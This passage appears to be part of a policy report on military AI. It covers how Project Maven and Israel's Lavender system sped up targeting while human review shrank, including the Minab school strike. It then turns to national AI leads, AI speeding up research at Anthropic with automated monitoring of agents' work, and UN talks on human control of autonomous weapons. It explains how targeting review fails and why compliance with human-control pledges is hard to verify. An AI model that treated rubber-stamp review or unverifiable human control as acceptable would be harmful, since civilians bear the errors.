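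Software can speed up targeting without reducing the time people spend on analysis. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, the programme behind the system, has said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took ten hours got 18 minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, only those 18 minutes would remain, and the work would be 33 times faster. But 1,000 targets would still need 300 hours of analysis, so a commander in a hurry would have to add staff or spend less than 18 minutes on each target.

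Estimates of how many people Maven replaces vary widely. CSIS reports that in American exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 using Maven matched a cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. According to an opinion piece in Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer said that 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and one person two weeks in 2026. That would be a 650- to 1,300-fold reduction in staff time, compared with about 100-fold in the exercises. It would also leave that person less than five minutes per target, assuming two 40-hour weeks.

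American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. By the White House's count, they had struck over 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 325 a day after the first day. That fits Al-Monitor's (2026) range of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks. AI had been part of American targeting for years, and *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies the scale and pace as the new element.

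The pace of the first day overstates how fast software can find targets, because many targets were already on file. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets that the United States has compiled over decades. Maven mainly helped staff to sort these, match them with weapons and send them on. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss how well the system had performed. The only published accuracy figures are from 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time that year, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since.

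### The school in Minab

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*). No published evidence contradicts him. But on the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties.

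The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, explains how the school got onto the list. The school stood on land that was once part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a photograph from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military in 2026, and Maven recommended it for the first day.

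Several groups, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, then reviewed the target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. If four reviewers each have an 80 percent chance of catching an error, and each uses a different source, only about one error in 600 gets past them all, but if all four read the same wrong record, the extra reviewers add almost no protection. An internet search could have revealed the school. Central Command's civilian-harm team might also have found it, but Hegseth's cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

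Officials disagree about how much the software contributed. In March, former officials told Albergotti that the people who build target lists were at fault, and he argued that software comparing old and new images might have caught the mistake. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

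A third account puts more of the blame on commanders. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date, for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, those warnings appeared in the platform that staff used to develop targets. In Bloomberg's account, by contrast, staff were reassured because the software showed no warning. Both accounts may be true of different people. Either way, the demand for more than 1,000 targets at once left little time to check this one.

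All three accounts rest on anonymous sources, most of whom have someone to protect. The Pentagon could settle much of the dispute by publishing its inquiry, but it had not done so by 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies. This suggests such a check was feasible, though it doesn't prove the check would have flagged the school.

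American forces have made similar mistakes before, including strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021 (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). Nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether AI has raised or lowered the share of strikes that go wrong. But even if that share stays constant, faster targeting leads to more mistakes. If one target in 200 is a mistake, going from 100 strikes a day to 1,000 raises the number of mistakes from one every two days to five a day.

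### Target lists in Gaza

Review time is a more pressing question for the Israeli military's systems in Gaza, because one of them listed people. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four tools. One tracked phones to monitor evacuation, "The Gospel" listed buildings to attack, "Lavender" rated people by their suspected links to armed groups, and "Where's Daddy?" was meant to determine when a target was at a particular location.

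The Israeli military's Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to anonymous Israeli intelligence officers whose accounts +972 published and Fortune (2024) summarised. At one point its list of potential targets had as many as 37,000 names. The officers said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, normally just to make sure the target was a man, and described people's role as a "rubber stamp" (Longreads' *Lavender* (2024)). The officers also said the army usually attacked the targeted men at home at night, with their families present, because they were easier to find there.

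One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names could approve them all in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, compared with about three years at ten minutes each. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be listed by mistake, and a check that looks only for women would miss nearly all the men among them.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It said the database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" (Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). *Expedient or Reckless?* also cites two Israeli academics who describe a later stage in which legal advisers and more senior officers examine the recommendations in a "target room". The military also said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definitions (The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*).

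The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. An army under pressure can require an independent examination while its staff spend only 20 seconds on it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* describes hurried reviews as a likely result of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. But Fortune could not verify the officers' stories, and a few anonymous people may not be typical. Only the military has the records of when analysts opened and approved each file, which would show how long they took.

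### Who chose, who approved and how long it took

The table puts the accounts side by side, including both versions of events in Gaza.

| War and system | Who chose the target | Who approved it | How long approval took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, terminal guidance | The pilot | The same pilot | Seconds, before the link fails |
| Ukraine, Russia's V2U as reported | Software, after launch | Nobody | No approval |
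| Iran, Maven | Analysts and software, partly from old lists | Officers | Unpublished; preparing lists fell from hours to minutes |
| Gaza, Lavender, by the officers' account | Software | An intelligence officer | About 20 seconds |
| Gaza, Lavender, by the military's account | Analysts, with software as an aid | Analysts and senior officers | Unpublished |

These times measure different things. A Ukrainian pilot who watches a truck for ten seconds sees the target itself, while an Israeli officer who spends 20 seconds on a name sees a database's records about a person and might not learn much more by looking longer. In Minab, the reviewers apparently had far more than 20 seconds and still approved a school as a target. The Ukrainian drone has the most autonomy in flight of the three weapons, but its pilot probably knows the most about what he is attacking.

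The sources also have reasons sometimes to exaggerate autonomy and sometimes to hide it. According to Al-Monitor, Palantir's chief executive has said that a system which shortens the process leading to a strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. After Minab, his company stressed how little responsibility it has for what goes into the system. Ukrainian manufacturers have reason to make their drones sound independent because they want orders and investment. The American and Israeli militaries face accusations of war crimes, which gives them reason to emphasise human decisions. Physical evidence such as wreckage and satellite images is harder to distort, but it shows what a weapon hit and seldom shows who chose the target.

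### Whether faster targeting uses up munitions

The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that faster targeting will lead to larger stockpiles, and its main evidence is the Tomahawk, the missile that hit the school. The war depleted the American stock, and the US Navy asked for a 1,200 percent increase in production. The institute concedes there is no evidence that targeting software caused this demand.

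There are other explanations. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack and would have used many missiles however it planned the attack. The institute also points out that the United States reportedly hit more targets in the first four days in Iran than in six months against the Islamic State, but the Islamic State had no navy or national air defences to bomb.

Still, the reported figures suggest how the effect could work. Rudaw, citing The Washington Post, says that Maven went from processing fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000 once it included language models. American forces struck about 340 a day on average. At fewer than 100 a day, the supply of targets would have limited the campaign. At 5,000, the limits were presumably missiles, aircraft and crews, so even faster software would not have led to more strikes. Commanders would, however, have had about 15 times as many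 targets as they could attack, and a strong argument for buying more weapons.

Better guidance reduces the number of drones needed to destroy a given number of targets. If 40 percent of drones hit, destroying 1,000 vehicles takes about 2,500 drones, and at 80 percent it takes 1,250. Ukraine has not cut production as its guidance improved, probably because it has far more targets than drones. An army with a limited number of targets might well buy fewer.

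Replacing the Tomahawks fired at Iran is not an arms race, but it could become part of one if rivals respond to Maven by building decoys and mobile launchers, as the institute expects. A force that can't tell decoys from launchers needs twice as many missiles when half the apparent targets are fake. The Navy's orders will provide some evidence. If they fall once its stock is back to the old level, the war explains them, but if the Navy keeps a much larger permanent stock because its software can now find targets for the extra missiles, the institute's case will be stronger.

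## Economic data on national leads in AI

The number of drones and missiles a country can build depends on its economy, and in the growth models, AI could lift one economy permanently above the rest. Economic data can help show whether this has started. The United States has far more computing power and investment than China or Europe, but its AI models are only slightly better, and AI has not yet changed national growth or employment much. However, AI is already speeding up the development of better AI inside at least one company.

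*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 paper by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI could separate leading countries from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did. The council also compares countries' AI investment, performance and adoption in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, where the United States ranks first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. These three categories are close to the hardware, technology and deployment gaps in Sytsma's model.

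### Chips and money

In May 2025, the United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the White House. This figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which adds up the performance of known clusters of AI chips. Its list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the total, so the 74 percent figure is too high if foreign clusters are harder to find than American ones. According to *US vs China*, a website that uses the same list, the United States had the equivalent of 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in March 2025 and China had 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

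Another method uses chip sales to estimate who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates this way that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The remaining 29 percent includes chips owned by other American companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that the data track ownership, not use. If a Chinese developer rented American-owned chips in a third country, those chips would still count toward the American total.

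China's own chips are far behind American ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This compares only two sites, but the White House economists also note that Chinese developers trained almost all their models on American hardware.

The gap in private investment is even wider. American AI companies attracted $109 billion in 2024 and Chinese ones $9 billion. For 2025, *US vs China* cites $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion from Stanford University's AI Index, so the ratio rose from 12 to 23. However, the Chinese government pays for much of the country's AI. The White House chapter cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025, and including it reduces that year's ratio to about four, without counting American public spending. The European Union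 also trails the United States, with roughly $50 billion in private funding between 2013 and 2024, compared with more than $470 billion.

### Why the models are closer than the budgets

This money has produced a surprisingly small lead in model quality. According to *US vs China*, the gap in scores between the best American and Chinese models was 2.7 percentage points in early 2026. In early 2023 it was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. The recent figure comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Voters can judge short answers fairly well, but their votes may not show which model would do better on a week of research.

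Researchers can also measure the lag in months, by finding when the leading model first reached a follower's current score. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run and modify it. The two companies have trailed the frontier by as little as two or three months and as much as ten to twelve. This range is more informative than any single figure, because the lag grows by a month every month until a developer releases a new model. Meta, an American company, and Mistral, a French one, also publish weights and have at times been about a year and a half behind. In December 2026, the strongest model with public weights is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which is some months behind the best closed models.

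Publicly released model weights limit how far any country can fall behind in model quality. A government in Brazil or Poland can download a model that would have been among the world's best a year earlier, without paying to develop it. This supports Davidson's argument that diffusion makes it hard for one country to outgrow the rest. But a country that relies on these models still needs chips to run them, and it depends on companies continuing to publish their best models.

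### Three answers about adoption

How widely countries use AI is harder to compare, because sources define use differently. In September 2025, about 10 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods and services. In another survey, 78 percent of organisations used AI in some way in 2024. According to the White House, about 45 percent of American businesses had a paid AI subscription by early 2026. All three figures can be right, since a bakery that pays for a chatbot to write its adverts may count as a user in the last two but not in the Census Bureau's.

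Company data at least use the same definition for every country. Israel and Singapore use Claude the most per person, and the United States accounts for only 19 percent of ChatGPT's traffic. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its service in China, so these data can't show whether China is ahead. The council's chapter has no common measure of adoption for the United States, China and the European Union. This is a serious gap because Ding's history suggests that wide use matters more in the long run than having the best model.

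### What a drone needs besides a model

Rankings based on investment and models also leave out manufacturing capacity. China makes roughly three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and the Chinese company DJI dominates the market for civilian drones. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, after it sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio had good software, but it lost its main battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone for several months.

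Suppose one country makes a million attack drones a year and 80 percent hit their targets, while its rival makes four million with worse software and 40 percent hit. The first country hits 800,000 targets and its rival hits 1.6 million. Perfect guidance would raise the first country's total only to a million. Against a rival whose drones hit 40 percent of the time, better guidance can make up for at most a 2.5-fold disadvantage in production.

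Model quality matters more in work that needs few physical parts, such as hacking or software research. A lead in manufacturing isn't permanent. South Korea and Japan also make batteries. AI that could design and run factories would help a country with better models catch up, but the country would still have to build the factories and secure the minerals, which takes years.

### AI's share of AI research

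Sytsma's model suggests that a lead is most likely to widen if AI improves itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads", the second-highest level, means that AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which is roughly equivalent to having a human on the loop. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

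Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as chat messages, which its own models rated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Other companies' figures would therefore be hard to compare with Anthropic's. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't show how much faster the research goes, since many of those tasks might matter little.

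METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

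If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, it alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is within the range Sytsma assumed for AI that only assists researchers, and well below the fourfold speed-up he used in his strongest case of self-improvement. This is consistent with METR's interviews, in which staff said that research advances mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous work. However, METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

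The estimate could be too high, because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the estimate properly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so a rival government that tests only public models could miss it.

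### People as the bottleneck

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the company's best model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the guess were right, the company would not necessarily move 12 times as fast, because of the weak-link effect that Jones and Tonetti describe. If 46 percent of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest went no faster, the whole would go only 1.7 times as fast.

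Checking AI agents' work seems to be one of the weak links. By August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week, so staff build tools to monitor agents instead. Another automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious, according to Mint.

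Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 programming sessions up to April 2026. It finds that people usually made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People with more expertise got more work out of each instruction.

Outside AI companies, the Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing whether AI can replace workers. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how many results were at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. A client still has to write the instructions and check whether each result is good enough, which may require an expert. The same month, Epoch AI tested six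 recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

### Productivity, pay and jobs

These advances have barely appeared in national statistics. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (May 2026) found no upturn in American patents per researcher and no narrowing of wage gaps between occupations. Those gaps might narrow if AI were taking over harder and harder work. The White House calculated that AI-related investment raised American output at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, but that figure measures the building of data centres rather than what people produce with them.

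The council also links AI to growth by noting that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year from late 2022, compared with 1.1 percent for the Group of Seven. The partnership began only in December 2025, so it can't have caused this growth, and its members may have grown quickly for reasons unrelated to AI.

Anthropic (2026) estimated from data on Claude use that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, or 1.0 to 1.2 points after allowing for tasks at which it fails. Even the smaller increase would return growth to its late-1990s level. However, the estimate extrapolates from individual tasks, and whole businesses have bottlenecks that single tasks don't.

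Employment data partly support the replacement theory for young workers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reviews the early studies. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to others. In August 2026 the same researchers put the gap with their peers at 19 percent, but found no widespread displacement. Danish data showed a similar decline among young workers, but it wasn't linked to whether their employers had adopted AI, so it may have another cause. Pay in the most exposed American sectors hasn't fallen, as it probably would if machines competed directly with all their workers. Firms may instead be hiring fewer beginners and keeping experienced staff. Anthropic now hires for a smaller share of junior technical positions.

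### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect the American economy. They described three scenarios for AI's abilities by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. They gave a 47 percent chance to a moderate scenario, in which AI can do five-day programming jobs.

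The table shows the median economist's forecasts. Most of them appear in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

| Forecast for 2050 | All scenarios considered | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work (62.6% in 2025) | 58% | 55% |
| Size of the economy | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |

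Even rapid progress would make the economy only 25 percent larger by 2050 than it would otherwise be, far short of the hundredfold leads in some of Sytsma's simulations. But the economists were very unsure, and their 80 percent range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent a year. If two countries started with equal economies and one grew at 7 percent for 25 years while the other grew at 2.5 percent, the first economy would end up nearly three times as large as the second.

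Respondents disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI won't settle their disagreement by itself. The 14 percent figure does look out of date, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about sixteenfold since the survey began. But the economists might now consider rapid progress more likely without changing their forecasts of its economic effects. Those forecasts also cover only the United States, so they don't show whether China would gain as much.

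Other estimates are even further apart. AI Frontiers contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach 18 percent growth a year. The annual rates differ by a factor of about 250. The article gives a factor of 25 because it compares a decade's gain with a single year's.

### Signs of a widening lead

A large lead may simply reflect years of higher spending. It will widen by itself only if being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead, and current data are too rough to show whether it does. The estimated ratio of American to Chinese computing power is 7.7. After one year, the ratio will be about 10 if the gap, measured in logarithms as in Sytsma's model, doubles every five years, and about 6 if it halves every five years. The estimate is based on only 10 to 20 percent of the world's clusters, so it could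 easily be wrong by that much.

A lag measured in months can also mislead. If Chinese models stay six months behind while progress becomes twice as fast, the gap in ability doubles even though the lag hasn't changed. Governments would need to track both the lag and the gap, and to include unreleased models, which only the companies developing them can now measure.

A lag that kept growing through several rounds of releases would be a stronger sign than one good year for American companies. So would research that expands with computing power instead of the number of researchers, which AI Frontiers treats as the main threshold for explosive growth. If the leader began paying for new chips with income from AI instead of money from outside investors, that would suggest Sytsma's loop from income to hardware was working. Productivity would also have to grow faster in the leading country than elsewhere,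 including in industries such as health care, where regulation slows adoption.

METR's finding shows that AI can speed up research at one company. This would widen a national lead only if Chinese developers sped up less, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of a Chinese developer. Some of the present growth also can't last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that the leading developers can expand for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, but after that, growth at the same pace would require transforming the whole economy. Until then, the figures could look much the same whether a lead is about to stall or about to become permanent.

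## Negotiations over human control of military AI

A government unsure whether its rival's lead will last may still want limits on how both use the technology. Negotiations provide some evidence of which limits rivals will accept. The United States, Russia and China have all endorsed human control in general terms. But the United States and Russia have resisted most rules that would add to the existing laws of war, and China has kept its position vague.

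### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The treaty has protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and many want a new protocol on them.

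The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. If each independently had just a 1 percent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only 28 percent of the time. In 2021 the parties agreed only to keep talking. According to Fortune (2021), the American representative called this "a dream mandate" because it didn't rule out any outcome.

In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts three years to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings.

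### What the experts agreed and what they cut

The experts agreed on a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons after long failing to do so. According to a machine-generated UN transcript of the final day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a weapon that searches for a class of target, but not one that attacks a particular formation that people have identified. The American directive makes almost the same distinction.

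The report also restricts weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, and requires "control and human judgment", where an earlier draft had "human judgment and control". According to another UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Türkiye said for the record that it does not read the phrase as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a weapon might satisfy the requirement without anyone approving or supervising its attacks, if a commander had set its limits beforehand.

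Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the group removed after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final report no longer mentions ethics or the design and development of weapons. It also drops the summer draft's requirement for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had praised that requirement as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

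The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that In den Bosch dropped one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. A commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point concludes that the report does "little more than reiterate" existing law. The report creates no new obligations, but it gives later negotiators an agreed definition.

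### The November 2026 conference

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55 percent of its members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such negotiations before the review conference in November. As the conference opened, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that both countries looked set to resist negotiations.

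The proposal failed. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

The parties agreed that the experts will "elaborate" an instrument within two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts can also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This is more than the parties achieved in 2021, because they now have a deadline and a text to work on. But they have committed only to further work, and any of them can still block the result in 2028.

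Some observers want a new process outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but South Africa and India, among others, warn against splitting the talks. States banned anti-personnel mines through a separate process in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours began to withdraw from it in 2025. A treaty on military AI without the main military powers could still influence manufacturers and public opinion, but it wouldn't limit the rivals whose competition is most dangerous.

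### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons aren't binding. The table combines votes from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

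| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI and international security, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Human control of nuclear command systems, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC. The vote shows that concern is widespread, but a state with few autonomous weapons gives up little by voting to restrict them.

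The United States and Russia both voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, although its main practical step was to arrange informal discussions in Geneva. Fear that a rival would cheat is very unlikely to explain their opposition to an agreement to talk.

The United States, Russia, Britain and France also voted against the nuclear resolution, which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. Their votes don't prove that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons, because the demand covers far more than the launch decision and the resolution presents it as a temporary measure until states eliminate nuclear weapons.

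### The declaration that major powers did not sign

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has produced legally non-binding political declarations. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* explains that the declaration was meant to put principles from the earlier summits into practice. It drew on an expert report that recommended human responsibility throughout a system's life and a ban on AI authorising nuclear strikes.

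China endorsed the first declaration in 2023 but not the second in 2024, which the United States and more than 60 other countries signed. The United States' later refusal to sign followed a change of president, so it may reflect the new administration's policy more than a lasting feature of the rivalry. The declarations are not legally binding, so fear of being bound while others cheat can't explain a refusal to sign.

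### Promises between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Chinese government's summary included the same point. The agreement covers only the final decision and doesn't mention software that detects an attack or advises a leader. Humans would still formally control the decision even if a president had eight minutes to act on an AI system's warning.

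President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Geneva conference. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

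The first of these two statements, if it became a rule, would require human control over any military decision. That would forbid a ship's defences from firing at a missile automatically, which American policy allows. A rule covering only major actions would let a general approve an offensive and then leave 10,000 drones to choose their own targets. It would probably allow even Russia's V2U drones, since a person presumably ordered their launch. Bessent was describing a private conversation, so his words may not be exactly what Xi accepted.

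TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are too loose to slow either country down.

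### Why compliance is hard to check

Human approval is a step in a weapon's software, so an inspection would prove little, because the army could change the code afterward. Even an honest government has reasons to keep its code secret, because an enemy could study it for ways to fool the weapon. Türkiye, for instance, stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report requires states to share source code or training data.

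A state could also keep a promise to require human approval through years of peace, then drop the requirement when a war began. Its rival would have no violation to detect until it was too late to change its own plans in response. This is a serious weakness because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on how quickly each side notices cheating.

Governments and campaigners have proposed several partial measures. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United States suggests voluntary exchanges about how states apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons. This could build some confidence, but each state would choose what to disclose. Legal reviews of new weapons are another option, although each state would conduct its own. Experts also couldn't agree on when a modified weapon needs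 a new review, an important question because a software update can change how an autonomous weapon behaves.

The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people might be easier to enforce after an attack, because victims and video provide evidence, but investigators would still have to show that software had selected the victims. Bessent has discussed a channel with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, through which the United States and China could notify each other of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Such a channel could help contain an accident even if neither side can inspect the other's weapons.

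AI may eventually help with inspections too. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, about the 2023 initiative, quotes a US official who thought AI could help to solve "complex verification challenges". It is more likely to help analyse satellite images than to prove which software a hidden drone will run next month.

A rule can work without inspections if breaking it brings little benefit. States have largely respected the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspection system, but few armies had much use for such lasers. An army under heavy jamming, by contrast, may depend on autonomy.

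### The arguments for and against binding rules

States disagree most about whether existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that the law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that such weapons could reduce harm in war. It said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia accepts human control but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. The United States rejects fixed thresholds that could constrain its operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said that countries face different security situations.

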